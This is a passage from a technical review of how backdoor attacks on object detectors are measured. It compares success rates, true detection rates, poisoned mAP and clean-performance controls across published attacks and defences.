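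Even that is optimistic for new scenes, because all the clips use the same T-shirt and some share a location. A version of the attack that only poisons the training data shows how much the location can matter. It averages 14.26% on Faster R-CNN, but most clips score far below that:

| Clips | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two at a car park entrance | 89.16% and 80.75% |
| A third at the same entrance | 5.21% |
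| The other 13 | 0% to 11.66% |

Without the two high-scoring clips, the average is 4.2%. Ma and colleagues conclude that this version is ineffective against Faster R-CNN. That fits most of the clips, but something about those two made this version work very well. Pooling the 10,700 frames into one figure would have hidden this difference. Only more filming at that entrance could show what the two clips had in common.

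Zhao and colleagues also average over videos, so each video has equal weight whatever its length. For relabelling the person with a YOLOv3 detector, three videos with changing umbrella positions score 98.77%, 99.42% and 95.68%, which average 97.96%. Pooling their 7,921 frames gives 97.7%, so the choice hardly matters there. It matters more for false triggers on YOLOv8, where the rates of 0.78%, 0% and 10.99% average 3.92% but pooling the frames gives 3.1%. Zhao and colleagues report 3.92% as the maximum false trigger rate, but it is the highest average across videos, and one video reached nearly 11%.

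Failures also come in clusters. In that video, the failed and falsely triggered frames occurred when the umbrella was close to the edge of the trigger condition. Holding an umbrella near that edge for two seconds produces 120 frames, all from one posture. Filming another person for two seconds would add more evidence than filming the same person for another minute.

In attacks on two objects at once, Zhao and colleagues count a frame as a success only if both the person and the umbrella meet the attacker's goal. Relabelling both succeeds in 99.99% of frames on average, compared with 97.96% for relabelling the person alone. These figures must come from separately trained detectors, because on a single detector the person changes in every frame where both objects change, so the rate for both could not be higher. They therefore don't show that the double attack is easier.

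An evaluator can get realistic margins of error from video by resampling whole clips instead of frames. The evaluator draws clips at random with replacement, computes the average, and repeats this a few thousand times to see how much the average varies. Keeping only one frame per second reduces duplication and saves labelling work, but frames from the same clip still share a scene, a camera and a person.

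The share of frames in which the attack succeeds also doesn't show when the misses occur. In a 12-second clip at 60 frames per second, a 90% success rate means that the detector finds the person in 72 of 720 frames. If those 72 frames are evenly spaced, it finds the person every sixth of a second, and software that tracks people between detections might never lose them. If those frames all come at the start, the detector finds the person for 1.2 seconds and then misses them for the remaining 10.8. The longest run of missed frames would distinguish the two cases.

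## Checking that the true label is gone

Chan and colleagues' rule counts car B as a full success for a misclassification attack, even though the detector still reports a "car" there. They did check whether true labels survived, but only by measuring average precision over the whole test set, which doesn't show how many objects kept their true label.

Researchers still use this rule. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a defence that tries to remove triggers from images, takes its success-rate measure from BadDet. Zhao and colleagues count the video frames in which the person "is misclassified", which does not specify how to score a frame with both the true and the wrong label.

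### How one object gets two labels

The Faster R-CNN code in the PyTorch software library, which Debian redistributes, turns proposed regions into detections as follows:

1. Give each region a score for every class, including "background". The scores add up to 1.
2. Turn every class except background into a separate candidate box with its own score.
3. Discard the candidates that score below a minimum.
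4. Run non-maximum suppression within each class.

The last step keeps both of car B's boxes. MMCV, another toolkit, gets the same result by shifting the boxes of different classes so far apart that boxes from one class can't overlap those from another.

This detector's scores for a region add up to 1, so car B's two boxes (0.55 and 0.70) would have to come from two neighbouring regions, one classified as a car and the other as a person. FCOS scores don't have to add up to 1, so a single location can produce both labels with high confidence.

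### The true detection rate

Dunnett and colleagues introduced a second measure to catch these cases, the true detection rate (TDR):

TDR = triggered objects still detected under their original class ÷ all triggered objects

They use an IoU cut-off of 0.5, as for the success rate. Car B counts towards both figures. These are their misclassification results on COCO:

| Detector | BadDet ASR | BadDet TDR | BadDet+ ASR | BadDet+ TDR |
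|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.45% | 75.94% | 99.28% | 2.78% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.48% | 44.74% | 99.45% | 3.18% |
| DINO | 99.26% | 58.34% | 97.27% | 1.54% |

The older attack has a slightly higher success rate than BadDet+ on all three detectors. But on FCOS, it leaves about three quarters of the objects with their true label, compared with fewer than 3% for BadDet+.

A low TDR can also come from a detector that misses many objects anyway, so TDR should be compared with recall on the same objects without the trigger. If the trigger never helps the detector find an object it had missed, the share of found objects that lose their true label is 1 − TDR ÷ recall. BadDet's TDR of 75.94% on FCOS would then mean that the attack removed the true label from about 5% of the found objects if recall were 80%, or about 20% if recall were 95%.

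TDR also helps judge defences. A defence that blurs an image until the detector finds nothing cuts the success rate of a misclassification attack to zero without recovering any objects. Dunnett and colleagues tried JPEG compression against BadDet+, and the best setting still left the attack success rate above 60% and TDR below 45%, so more than half of the triggered signs were still missing their true label.

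### How many labels the attack replaced

The replacement rate, as used here, is the share of objects that the detector reports as the target class and no longer as their own class. An evaluator can calculate it from the detector's output, but a reader who has just ASR and TDR can only work out limits on it.

ASR includes both the replaced objects and those with two labels. The objects with two labels also count towards TDR, so they can't make up more than TDR. Subtracting them from ASR leaves at least ASR − TDR. The replaced objects all have the target label and have all lost their own, so their share can't exceed ASR or 1 − TDR. Therefore

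ASR − TDR ≤ replacement rate ≤ the smaller of ASR and 1 − TDR

Dunnett and colleagues don't publish a replacement rate, so the limits below are calculated from their figures. If ASR − TDR is negative, the lower limit is zero.

| Test | Replacement rate, at least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| BadDet, FCOS, COCO | 23.5% | 24.1% |
| BadDet, Faster R-CNN, COCO | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| BadDet, DINO, COCO | 40.9% | 41.7% |
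| BadDet+, FCOS, COCO | 96.5% | 97.2% |
| BadDet, Faster R-CNN, photographed signs | 0% | 1.0% |
| BadDet+, FCOS, photographed signs | 40.8% | 55.6% |

In the fifth row, the ASR is 94.06% and the TDR is 99.01%, so at least 93% of the signs had both labels, and the attack replaced the true label on fewer than 1%.

The traffic-sign figures for fixed positions are averages over three trigger placements, but the limits still hold for the average replacement rate. The gap between the lower and upper limits equals the smallest of ASR, 1 − ASR, TDR and 1 − TDR. It is narrow on COCO because every ASR there is close to 100%, and wide in the last row because neither ASR nor TDR is close to 0% or 100%.

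The replacement rate can fall much more than the attack success rate (ASR). When Dunnett and colleagues switched from fixed to random trigger positions for BadDet on FCOS, with triggers pasted onto traffic signs, ASR fell from 93.25% to 84.90%, a drop of about 8 points. TDR rose from 34.46% to 66.96%, so the replacement rate fell from at least 58.8% to at most 33.0%, a drop of more than 25 points. Reporting only ASR would therefore understate how much the attack weakened.

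### Why some detectors keep the old label

The same attack leaves very different numbers of true labels on different detectors. These are the results for pasted triggers on traffic signs, with fixed positions:

| Detector | BadDet ASR | BadDet TDR | BadDet+ ASR | BadDet+ TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.25% | 34.46% | 96.41% | 6.75% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.74% | 85.74% | 97.77% | 4.12% |
| DINO | 94.05% | 5.77% | 95.74% | 2.00% |
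| YOLOv5 | 96.57% | 3.14% | 91.97% | 7.54% |

In an appendix, Dunnett and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to how training matches predictions to labelled objects. Faster R-CNN and FCOS match many predictions to the same object. If an attacker relabels a car as a person, the training signal is spread over all of them, so a single prediction that still gives "car" a high score adds little to the total error but can be enough to put a "car" box in the output. One-to-one matching, the group in which they place DINO and YOLO, concentrates the signal on a single prediction, which makes the old label easier to suppress.

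This fits the traffic signs but not COCO, where BadDet leaves more true labels on DINO (58.34%) than on Faster R-CNN (44.74%). YOLOv5 is also a doubtful example of one-to-one matching. According to the documentation from Ultralytics, its developer, YOLOv5 widens the range for the position of a box's centre within the detector's grid, so several predictions can match one true box.

Their other explanation is the loss function, the formula that training uses to penalise errors. YOLOv5 uses binary cross-entropy, while FCOS and DINO use focal loss, which plays down errors that are already small. Suppose a car relabelled "person" still gets a "car" score p. The two penalties for that score, leaving out a constant weight, are:

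Binary cross-entropy = −log(1 − p)

Focal loss, at its usual setting = −p² × log(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 the penalties are similar, 2.30 for cross-entropy and 1.87 for focal loss. At p = 0.3 they are 0.36 and 0.03, so focal loss does little to lower a true label's score once it is already low. This would explain why FCOS and DINO keep more true labels than the other detectors on COCO. But it can't explain why Faster R-CNN, which uses ordinary cross-entropy, keeps by far the most on traffic signs. Neither explanation accounts for both datasets.

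The amount of poisoned data also matters. On traffic signs, poisoning more images removed most of BadDet's double labels on DINO and YOLOv5, but some remained on FCOS and Faster R-CNN even at a 100% poisoning rate. Dunnett and colleagues trained BadDet+ at a 50% poisoning rate and BadDet at its original default, which was 30% in Chan and colleagues' regional misclassification experiments. Some of BadDet+'s advantage on DINO may therefore come from the extra poisoned data rather than from its penalty on the true label.

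On YOLOv5, the older attack does better on both measures. Its replacement rate is at least 93.4%, against at most 92.0% for BadDet+. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that binary cross-entropy already suppresses the true label, so a further penalty only destabilises training. However, their appendix discusses a penalty weight of 1, while the YOLOv5 results used 0.001. With a weight this small, other differences may matter more. For BadDet+, for example, they first trained a clean traffic-sign detector and then fine-tuned it on poisoned data.

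YOLO26 would allow a cleaner test of the matching explanation. According to Ultralytics, it has two output stages that share the rest of the network, one trained with many predictions per object and the other with a single prediction. An evaluator could backdoor one model and compute TDR for each stage. The evaluator should also record which stage produced the results, since Ultralytics' *New Release* notes for version 8.4.142 list the stage with many predictions and suppression as the default. The single-prediction stage doesn't rule out double labels either, because Ultralytics' settings documentation, *predict args*, warns that the same detection can appear under several classes.

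### Whether faint boxes inflate TDR

A low confidence threshold lets faint boxes count as surviving labels, and Dunnett and colleagues don't state theirs. If they kept the default in PyTorch's FCOS code, it was 0.2. That is even more lenient than it looks, because the code computes the score as

score = √(class probability × centredness)

where centredness is the network's estimate of how close the location is to the middle of the object. A "car" probability of 0.10 with a centredness of 0.80 gives a score of 0.28, so the box stays. The 75.94% on FCOS could therefore include many cars that the detector considers much more likely to be people.

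Faster R-CNN could have the same problem. If one region scores 0.90 for "person" and 0.07 for "car", the detector gives the object two labels at a threshold of 0.05 but only one at 0.5.

Even if both attacks were measured at the same threshold, the size of the gap between them could depend heavily on that threshold. BadDet+'s low TDR shows that it usually pushes the true label's score below the threshold, but BadDet might leave that score only slightly above it.

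Raising the threshold never increases TDR. At a threshold of 0.6, car B keeps only its "person" box, so the double label becomes a replacement. Plotting TDR and ASR against the threshold would show how much of BadDet's TDR comes from low-confidence boxes. If TDR dropped to 10% at a threshold of 0.5 while ASR stayed near 99%, the criticism of BadDet would be much weaker for anyone who runs the detector at that threshold.

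### When an added label is enough

Some attackers don't need to remove the true label. Chan and colleagues give the example of a security system that mistakes a malicious car for a person authorised to enter. The extra "person" box on car B is enough if the gate opens whenever the detector reports a person, but not if the gate stays shut whenever the detector reports a car.

What decides the matter is how the software that receives the detections handles two overlapping boxes with different labels. Each rule calls for a different success rate:

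| Rule for the gate | Result for car B | Rate that measures the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Open for any "person" box | opens | ASR |
| Keep the higher-scoring label on each object, and open if it is "person" | opens | share of objects on which "person" is reported and outscores any true label |
| Open for a "person" box unless the same object also has a "car" box | stays shut | replacement rate |
| Open unless there is a "car" box | opens only if the "car" box goes | 1 − TDR, compared with the rate without the trigger |

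The second rule is common in practice because users can switch on suppression across all classes, which Ultralytics leaves off by default. Car B's two boxes have IoUs of 0.85 and 0.80 with the true box, so their IoU with each other is at least 0.65. This exceeds Ultralytics' default overlap limit of 0.5, so suppression across classes would remove the "car" box and keep the higher-scoring "person" box. The detector's TDR would then be lower with no change to the model.

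ASR and TDR show only that the rate under this second rule lies between the replacement rate and ASR, a range of 23.5% to 99.45% for BadDet on FCOS. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to compare the scores of the two labels on each object. Chan and colleagues' original detectors gave most successfully relabelled objects a target-class score above 0.93, which suggests that the false label would often score higher, but Dunnett and colleagues trained different detectors, whose scores may differ.

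Suppression across classes can also remove correct detections on clean images. The motorcyclist and motorbike with an IoU of 0.69 are two real objects, but at an IoU limit of 0.5 the detector would output only one of them.

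## Using average precision on triggered images as an attack score

To compute a success rate, researchers must choose a confidence threshold, a matching rule and a denominator. Some avoid most of these choices by adding the trigger to the test images and computing AP or mAP as they would for any detector. They still have to decide which labels to score the predictions against, and that choice determines whether a high score means the attack worked or failed.

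### The attacker's labels or the true ones

Chan and colleagues compute AP on triggered images in both ways. Their names for the results are easy to confuse:

| Name in BadDet | Labels | Classes | Result if misclassification works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class attack AP | attacker's | target class | high |
| Attack mAP | attacker's | all | high |
| Target class attack + benign AP | true | target class | low |
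| Attack + benign mAP | true | all | low |

Later papers call attack + benign mAP "poisoned mAP". For disappearance attacks, target class attack AP has no meaning, because the attacker's labels contain no objects of the target class.

A reader who confuses the attacker's labels with the true labels will interpret the score backwards. *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) describes a YOLOv7 detector that classifies a deadly mushroom as edible when the trigger is present. Its mAP is 95.6% on clean images and 99.6% on triggered ones, which the paper presents as proof that the attack works. If the mAP on triggered images were computed against the true labels, 99.6% would mean that the trigger had no effect.

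Scoring against the attacker's labels also counts correct detections of objects that already belonged to the target class. In BadDet's misclassification tests, every object is labeled "person", including the real people. After Chan and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored Faster R-CNN on clean VOC images, global misclassification succeeded on only 13.9% of objects, but attack AP was still 34.9. The detector's AP for people on clean images was 84.3. If a third of the objects were people, they would contribute about 28 of the 34.9 points.

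The attacker's labels also hide double labels. The "car" box that survives on car B costs nothing, because the attacker's labels contain no cars and there is no "car" AP to lower. Against the true labels, the same box is a true positive and keeps the "car" AP up. Poisoned mAP can therefore give a rough idea of whether an attack replaces labels or only adds them, as in these BadDet results for Faster R-CNN on VOC2007:

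| Attack | ASR | Clean mAP | Poisoned mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional misclassification | 88.2% | 67.2 | 29.1 |
| Global misclassification | 61.5% | 66.4 | 57.3 |

Global misclassification gives 61.5% of objects a "person" box but lowers mAP by only 14%. If that share of objects in every class had lost its true label, mAP should have fallen by about 60%, so most of these objects probably kept a box with their true label. This is only a hint, because the two figures weight classes differently and some of the kept boxes may have very low scores, which AP still counts. TDR would directly measure how many objects kept their true label.

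### An attack judged by the fall in mAP

Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced UBA, the disappearance attack in several of Dunnett and colleagues' comparisons, in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*. They quantify its effect by the fall in mAP and related AP figures when every object in the COCO test images carries a trigger, and they report no success rate. The trigger is a white patch at the centre of the object, a tenth of the width and height of its box.

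The backdoored Faster R-CNN scores 36.9 mAP on clean images and 10.6 on triggered ones. A clean detector scores 35.2 on the triggered images, so the patch itself hides little. The last two columns below show how much of the clean score remains at a lenient and a strict IoU cut-off.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Poisoned mAP | Remaining at IoU 0.5 | Remaining at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.9 | 10.6 | 35% | 25% |
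| Sparse R-CNN | 39.0 | 7.7 | 25% | 17% |
| TOOD | 41.1 | 13.5 | 38% | 30% |

If the attack removed a random share of the boxes, the last two columns should be about equal. A smaller share of AP remains at the strict cut-off on all three detectors, which suggests that some of the surviving boxes fit their objects badly. The attack may also spare more of the objects whose boxes were loose to begin with. On Faster R-CNN, AP falls to 36% of its clean value for small objects and 19% for medium-sized ones.

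Luo and colleagues also use poisoned mAP to test whether pruning removes the backdoor. Poisoned mAP fell further as they pruned more of the network, and they concluded that the attack resists pruning. But pruning can ruin ordinary detection, as it did for the AnywhereDoor detector, and a ruined detector has a low poisoned mAP whether or not the backdoor still works. If pruning left the detector reporting nothing, poisoned mAP would be 0.

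A rise in poisoned mAP after a defence is better evidence, because the detector can score well only by finding the triggered objects and classifying them correctly. *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) evaluates a backdoor defence this way, using the same kind of white patch and triggers throughout the COCO test set.

### Why a low AP does not prove disappearance

Suppose a test set has four objects of one class. One detector finds all four but ranks a false box just ahead of each correct one. Another detector misses two objects and reports no false boxes.

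| Detector | Ranking | Precision at each object found | AP | Objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four found, four false boxes | false, true, false, true, false, true, false, true | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0% |
| Two found, no false boxes | true, true | 1, 1 | 2 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 | 50% |

AP is 0.5 if one further false box ranks ahead of each object, although no object has vanished. It is also 0.5 if half the objects vanish and there are no false boxes. More generally, AP is 1 ÷ (m + 1) if m further false boxes rank ahead of each object, and 1 − v if a share v of the objects vanishes with no false boxes. Nine false boxes per object therefore lower AP to 0.1, the same as losing 90% of the objects.

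Badly placed boxes can have a similar effect. If a perfect detector's boxes all shifted until their IoU with the true boxes was 0.67, they would pass only four of the ten cut-offs in the stricter version of mAP. The mAP would drop from 100 to 40, but a disappearance rate with a cut-off of 0.5 would still be zero.

Two attacks in *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) show how misleading the score can be. SPONGE floods the output with false boxes, while BLINDING makes the detector classify everything as background. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, SPONGE lowers mAP from 35.8 to 0.4 and BLINDING lowers it from 36.0 to 6.6. Poisoned mAP alone would suggest that SPONGE is the better way to make objects disappear. Zhang and colleagues also take BLINDING's mAP of under 15 to mean that the detector misses most objects. That is probably true given how they train it, but the mAP can't establish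 it.

The *TIDE* toolbox (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) can separate the causes. It sorts errors into six types: wrong class, poor position, both at once, duplicate boxes, boxes on background, and missed objects. It then corrects one type at a time and measures how much AP rises. In the example above, removing the false boxes raises the first detector's AP to 1. For the second detector, TIDE removes the two missed objects from the count of true objects, which also raises AP to 1.

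The gains from correcting each problem alone don't have to add up to the total loss. If two of the four objects vanish and a false box ranks ahead of each of the other two, AP is 0.25. Correcting either problem alone raises it to 0.5, a gain of 0.25, but correcting both raises it to 1.

TIDE also counts missed objects more narrowly than a disappearance rate does. If the only box near a triggered sign has the right class and an IoU of 0.3, TIDE counts a position error, while the success rate used by Dunnett and colleagues counts a disappearance. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) uses TIDE's six error types without AP, because AP needs a confidence score for every box. The same approach would work for a backdoored model that gives no scores.

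### Poisoned mAP beside the success rate

Dunnett and colleagues computed both poisoned mAP and the disappearance rate for UBA and BadDet+ on COCO:

| Attack and detector | Clean mAP | Poisoned mAP | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBA, Faster R-CNN | 20.41 | 3.75 | 44.35% |
| UBA, FCOS | 37.59 | 4.89 | 28.65% |
| UBA, DINO | 41.58 | 0.19 | 97.88% |
| BadDet+, Faster R-CNN | 36.07 | 0.07 | 98.46% |
| BadDet+, FCOS | 37.99 | 0.26 | 96.95% |
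| BadDet+, DINO | 44.43 | 0.86 | 97.59% |

On FCOS, UBA reduces mAP by 87%, yet the detector still finds more than 70% of the triggered objects under their true class. Dunnett and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to duplicate detections and UBA's phantom boxes. On Faster R-CNN, the backdoored detector's clean mAP is only 20.41, compared with 37.0 for a clean detector, so part of the low poisoned mAP is not due to the trigger.

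They conclude that poisoned mAP alone is not a reliable sign of success. The table supports this for the size of the effect, but poisoned mAP ranks the attacks quite well. Sorting the six rows by poisoned mAP gives the same order as sorting them by ASR, except that BadDet+ on FCOS and BadDet+ on DINO swap places, and their ASRs differ by less than a point.

ASR and poisoned mAP may also come from different test images. Dunnett and colleagues compute ASR on copies with one triggered object each, while the original UBA test puts a trigger on every object. If they kept triggers on every object for poisoned mAP, neighbouring triggers could have reinforced each other and suppressed more objects than the ASR indicates.

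If they used the single-trigger copies for both figures, they probably scored mAP on the triggered objects alone, since the untouched objects would otherwise have kept it well above 0.07. That scoring has to ignore correct detections of the untouched objects, because otherwise a working detector would be charged with up to seven false positives on a street scene with eight cars and one trigger. Computing both figures from the same saved boxes, with a trigger on every object, would remove the doubt.

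### When the average hides a lost class

Poisoned mAP can also make a strong attack look harmless. Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack removes only people, and the other classes keep their AP. If nothing else changes,

Fall in mAP = fall in the target class's AP ÷ number of classes

With Faster R-CNN on VOC, AP for people drops from 76.6 on clean images to 27.1 on triggered ones. That loss of 49.5 points should lower mAP by about 2.5, since mAP averages over 20 classes. The published mAP falls by 2.2, from 76.7 to 74.5. COCO has 80 classes, so the same loss in one class would lower mAP by only a quarter as much.

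| Detector and dataset | AP for people, clean | AP for people, triggered | mAP, clean | mAP, triggered | Relative fall in AP for people | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 76.6 | 27.1 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 65% | 67.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 56.8 | 11.2 | 36.9 | 36.1 | 80% | 80.0% |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 76.8 | 51.0 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 34% | 55.3% |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 75.3 | 32.1 | 53.9 | 53.5 | 57% | 57.4% |

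Chan and colleagues say that mAP should stay close to its clean value in this test, and they use the AP for people to show that the attack works. An evaluator who looked only at mAP on COCO would see a loss of less than a point, even though 80% of the people had vanished from the Faster R-CNN output.

AP for the target class matches the ASR much more closely. Its relative fall is within three percentage points of the ASR in three of the four rows. The exception is YOLOv3 on VOC, with a fall of 34% and an ASR of 55.3%. This may be because a box whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.3 counts as vanished at a threshold of 0.5 but stays in the ranking that AP uses. If few false boxes rank above it, it still adds nearly as much to AP as before.

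### When AP is the right score

AP needs no confidence threshold, and it counts false alarms. An evaluator who reported only the disappearance rate would miss UBA's phantom boxes, which could make a car brake for no reason.

However, AP can hide a successful attack because it doesn't apply a score threshold. A trigger that halved every score would leave AP unchanged, even if most boxes fell below the user's threshold.

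Poisoned mAP suits an attacker who wants the detector to fail across the whole scene, whether through missed objects, wrong labels or false boxes. Zhang and colleagues define their goal this way. But mAP doesn't measure one of SPONGE's effects, which is to slow the detector by giving it far more boxes to process. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, the average time per image rose from about 0.7 to 7.3 seconds.

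The score is less fair to attacks with narrower goals. Zhang and colleagues also tested BadDet's regional misclassification with a single, randomly placed trigger per image, and mAP fell only from 35.1 to 25.8 on Faster R-CNN and COCO. They count this as weak performance, but a regional attack is meant to change only the object at the trigger, so even a perfect one would leave detections in the rest of the image unchanged.

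If the attacker wants to hide one class, AP for that class is a better attack score than mAP. Researchers need a success rate to claim that a given share of objects disappeared.

### Choosing test models by poisoned mAP

Wang and colleagues use poisoned mAP to select detectors for their study. Their method, DistScan, looks for backdoors in the boxes a detector produces before non-maximum suppression. To test it, they needed detectors with working backdoors, so they kept a backdoored detector only if its mAP at IoU 0.5 was above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones (60 and 5 on the scale used above).

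They applied this filter to three attacks that affect the whole scene: BadDet's global misclassification, BLINDING and SPONGE. It selects detectors that collapse almost completely when the trigger appears. Zhang and colleagues' published results show how strict that is. These are their poisoned mAP figures at IoU 0.5:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, COCO | Faster R-CNN, VOC | YOLOv5, COCO | YOLOv5, VOC |
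|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global misclassification | 34.0 | 49.4 | 23.5 | 35.2 |
| BLINDING | 14.2 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 28.4 |
| SPONGE | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

Only three of the twelve detectors score below 5, and two of those fail the other condition because their clean mAP on COCO is below 60. The third, SPONGE on Faster R-CNN and VOC, meets both conditions. Even Zhang and colleagues' clean detectors score only 58.1 and 53.7 on COCO, so Wang and colleagues must have trained more accurate detectors or tested them on easier images.

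For global misclassification, the filter has the useful side effect of usually rejecting a detector that adds "person" to every object but keeps the true labels, because its poisoned mAP would be well above 5. But the filter also rejects a detector that relabels half of the objects in every scene, which could be just as dangerous on a road.

The filter doesn't check that each detector fails in the intended way. If training for BLINDING produced a detector that scattered false boxes, its poisoned mAP could fall below 5, and the detector would enter the pool as a disappearance attack.

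Attacks on a single class can't pass. On VOC, destroying one class completely lowers mAP by at most 5 points, so a detector that starts above 60 would still be above 55. This rules out BadDet's disappearance attack. It also rules out its generation attack, because false "person" boxes lower only the AP for people.

DistScan's average accuracy of 96.99% therefore applies to detectors with extreme backdoors. In a further test on VOC, Wang and colleagues added BadDet's generation, regional misclassification and disappearance attacks, along with two more detector designs. They must have used a different rule to include at least some of these detectors. DistScan's AUROC averaged 0.87 in this test, compared with about 0.97 in the main tests. AUROC is the chance that the method scores a randomly chosen backdoored detector as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

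The drop could come from the narrower attacks or from the new detector designs. Wang and colleagues could test this by keeping the design fixed and building pools at several levels of attack success, such as 30%, 60% and 90%, measured by the success rate that fits each goal.

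## Measuring clean performance and running the controls

A success rate or a poisoned mAP describes one detector on one set of images. To find out how much of it the backdoor caused, the evaluator needs three more measurements. Luo and colleagues made all four for UBA, their disappearance attack. These are the mAP figures for Faster R-CNN on COCO:

| | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
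| **Clean detector** | 37.4: how well this kind of detector normally works | 35.2: what the trigger does without a backdoor |
| **Backdoored detector** | 36.9: what the poisoned training cost | 10.6: the attack, mixed with the other two effects |

The trigger lowers the backdoored detector's score by 26.3 points and the clean detector's by 2.2, so the backdoor accounts for about 24 points of the drop. The same subtraction gives 27.0 points for Sparse R-CNN and 25.1 for TOOD.

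### A clean detector trained in the same way

The left-hand column is a fair comparison only if the two detectors differ in nothing but the poisoned data. A clean detector downloaded from the internet may have had more training, started from different weights or used larger images. The safest control uses the attacker's training recipe, with the original images and labels in place of the poisoned ones.

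Dunnett and colleagues do this differently for traffic signs. Their baseline is the clean detector they fine-tuned to make the BadDet+ detector, so the backdoored detector had more training. If the extra training raised the score by 2 points and the backdoor lowered it by 3, the published loss would be 1 point. They could check for this by training the baseline on clean images for the same additional time.

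Their DINO results on COCO also need such a check. The clean detector scores 50.4 and the seven backdoored ones score between 38.01 and 46.08, so the mildest attack seems to lower the score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.0 for FCOS. DINO may be easier to damage, though one of the BadDet attacks lowers its score on traffic signs by only 1.2 points. Part of the loss on COCO could come from retraining, whether or not the data is poisoned.

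A mismatch can also make the attack look better than it is. In a car park test by Yin and colleagues, AP for people was 88.3 with the clean thermal detector and 9.2 points higher with a backdoored one. A backdoor that hides cars is unlikely to make a detector better at finding people. The validation set had only about 79 images, so the gain may be partly due to chance. The backdoored detector may also have learned from extra frames, since the team filmed 472 images with the trigger on the same route. Whatever the cause, an error of that size could hide a serious loss of clean performance.

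### Points or percentages

Lu and colleagues report the loss in mAP points, while Dunnett and colleagues plot the "mAP ratio", which is the backdoored detector's mAP divided by the clean detector's. The relative loss is 1 minus that ratio. The table gives both losses, using mAP averaged over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Attack and detector | Clean detector | Backdoored detector | Loss in points | Relative loss |
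|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnywhereDoor, DETR, VOC | 63.9 | 61.0 | 2.9 | 4.5% |
| AnywhereDoor, DETR, COCO | 25.2 | 22.0 | 3.2 | 12.7% |
| BadDet+ disappearance, Faster R-CNN, COCO | 37.0 | 36.07 | 0.9 | 2.5% |
| BadDet+ disappearance, DINO, COCO | 50.4 | 44.43 | 6.0 | 11.8% |
| UBA, Faster R-CNN, COCO, original | 37.4 | 36.9 | 0.5 | 1.3% |
| UBA, Faster R-CNN, COCO, retrained by Dunnett and colleagues | 37.0 | 20.41 | 16.6 | 45% |

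The detectors in the two AnywhereDoor rows lost a similar number of points, but the one on COCO lost nearly three times as large a share of its score. That share was also slightly larger than the share lost by the BadDet+ detector that dropped 6 points. Publishing both mAP figures lets readers calculate the absolute and relative losses.

The last two rows describe the same attack on the same kind of detector. Luo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data, while Dunnett and colleagues give 25% as the original setting, so Dunnett and colleagues may have used a much higher rate. UBA also marks vanished objects with boxes of zero width and height, which may have disrupted their training code. When they deleted the boxes instead, Faster R-CNN scored 36.55. Either way, 45% is a poor estimate of how much the attack has to reduce clean performance.

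Chan and colleagues report that all their attacks reduce clean performance by less than 10%. With a clean mAP of about 38, that could mean a drop of up to 3.8 points if the percentage is relative, or up to 10 points if it is absolute.

### Which mAP to compare

The mAP at IoU 0.5 can miss damage to the fit of the boxes. Liu and colleagues report three versions for DETOUR, and the attack with the largest loss is untargeted generation:

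| Version of mAP | Clean detector | Backdoored detector | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU 0.5 | 72.24 | 64.44 | 10.8% |
| IoU 0.75 | 57.02 | 46.97 | 17.6% |
| Average from 0.5 to 0.95 | 53.75 | 44.82 | 16.6% |

An evaluator who used only the lenient cut-off would miss more than a third of the relative loss. This matters more for a robot arm that has to grip the object than for a camera that only counts people.

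The stricter mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds, can make a loss look smaller in points because its scores are lower. Zhao and colleagues report that misclassification training lowers YOLOv3's mAP at IoU 0.5 from 68.86 to 67.96, and its averaged mAP from 53.70 to 53.23. The losses are 0.9 and 0.5 points, but they are closer in relative terms, at 1.3% and 0.9%.

Reporting clean performance at several IoU cut-offs also helps to catch mistakes. For untargeted misclassification, DETOUR's detector scores 2.2 points below the clean one at IoU 0.5 and 3.2 points below at 0.75, yet 3.2 points above it on the average over cut-offs. For all three figures to be right, it would have to be much better than the clean detector at the strictest cut-offs, so a misprint is more likely.

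That figure affects the comparison between attacks. Liu and colleagues say DETOUR preserves clean performance better than its three baselines, which they average together, but much of the baselines' loss comes from one of them, SIG. The BadNets baseline loses 1.2 points at IoU 0.5, averaged over the six goals, against 2.3 for DETOUR, and 1.6 against 3.2 at IoU 0.75. The two are level only on the 0.5 to 0.95 average, which includes the doubtful figure.

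Since every version of mAP ignores the size of the scores, the evaluator should also compare clean recall and precision at the user's threshold.

### Weak baselines

A small loss means little if the clean detector was poor to begin with. Lu and colleagues start from low scores on COCO with all three of their detectors:

| Detector | Baseline in AnywhereDoor | Baseline elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 31.9 | 37.4 (Luo and colleagues) |
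| DETR | 25.2 | 53.75 (Liu and colleagues) |
| YOLOv3 | 27.3 | 53.70 (Zhao and colleagues) |

Some of these gaps may have innocent causes, such as smaller input images. The DETR comparison is also doubtful, because Liu and colleagues say they tested on COCO but use VOC's class names, such as "aeroplane" and "motorbike". If they tested on VOC, a higher score would be expected.

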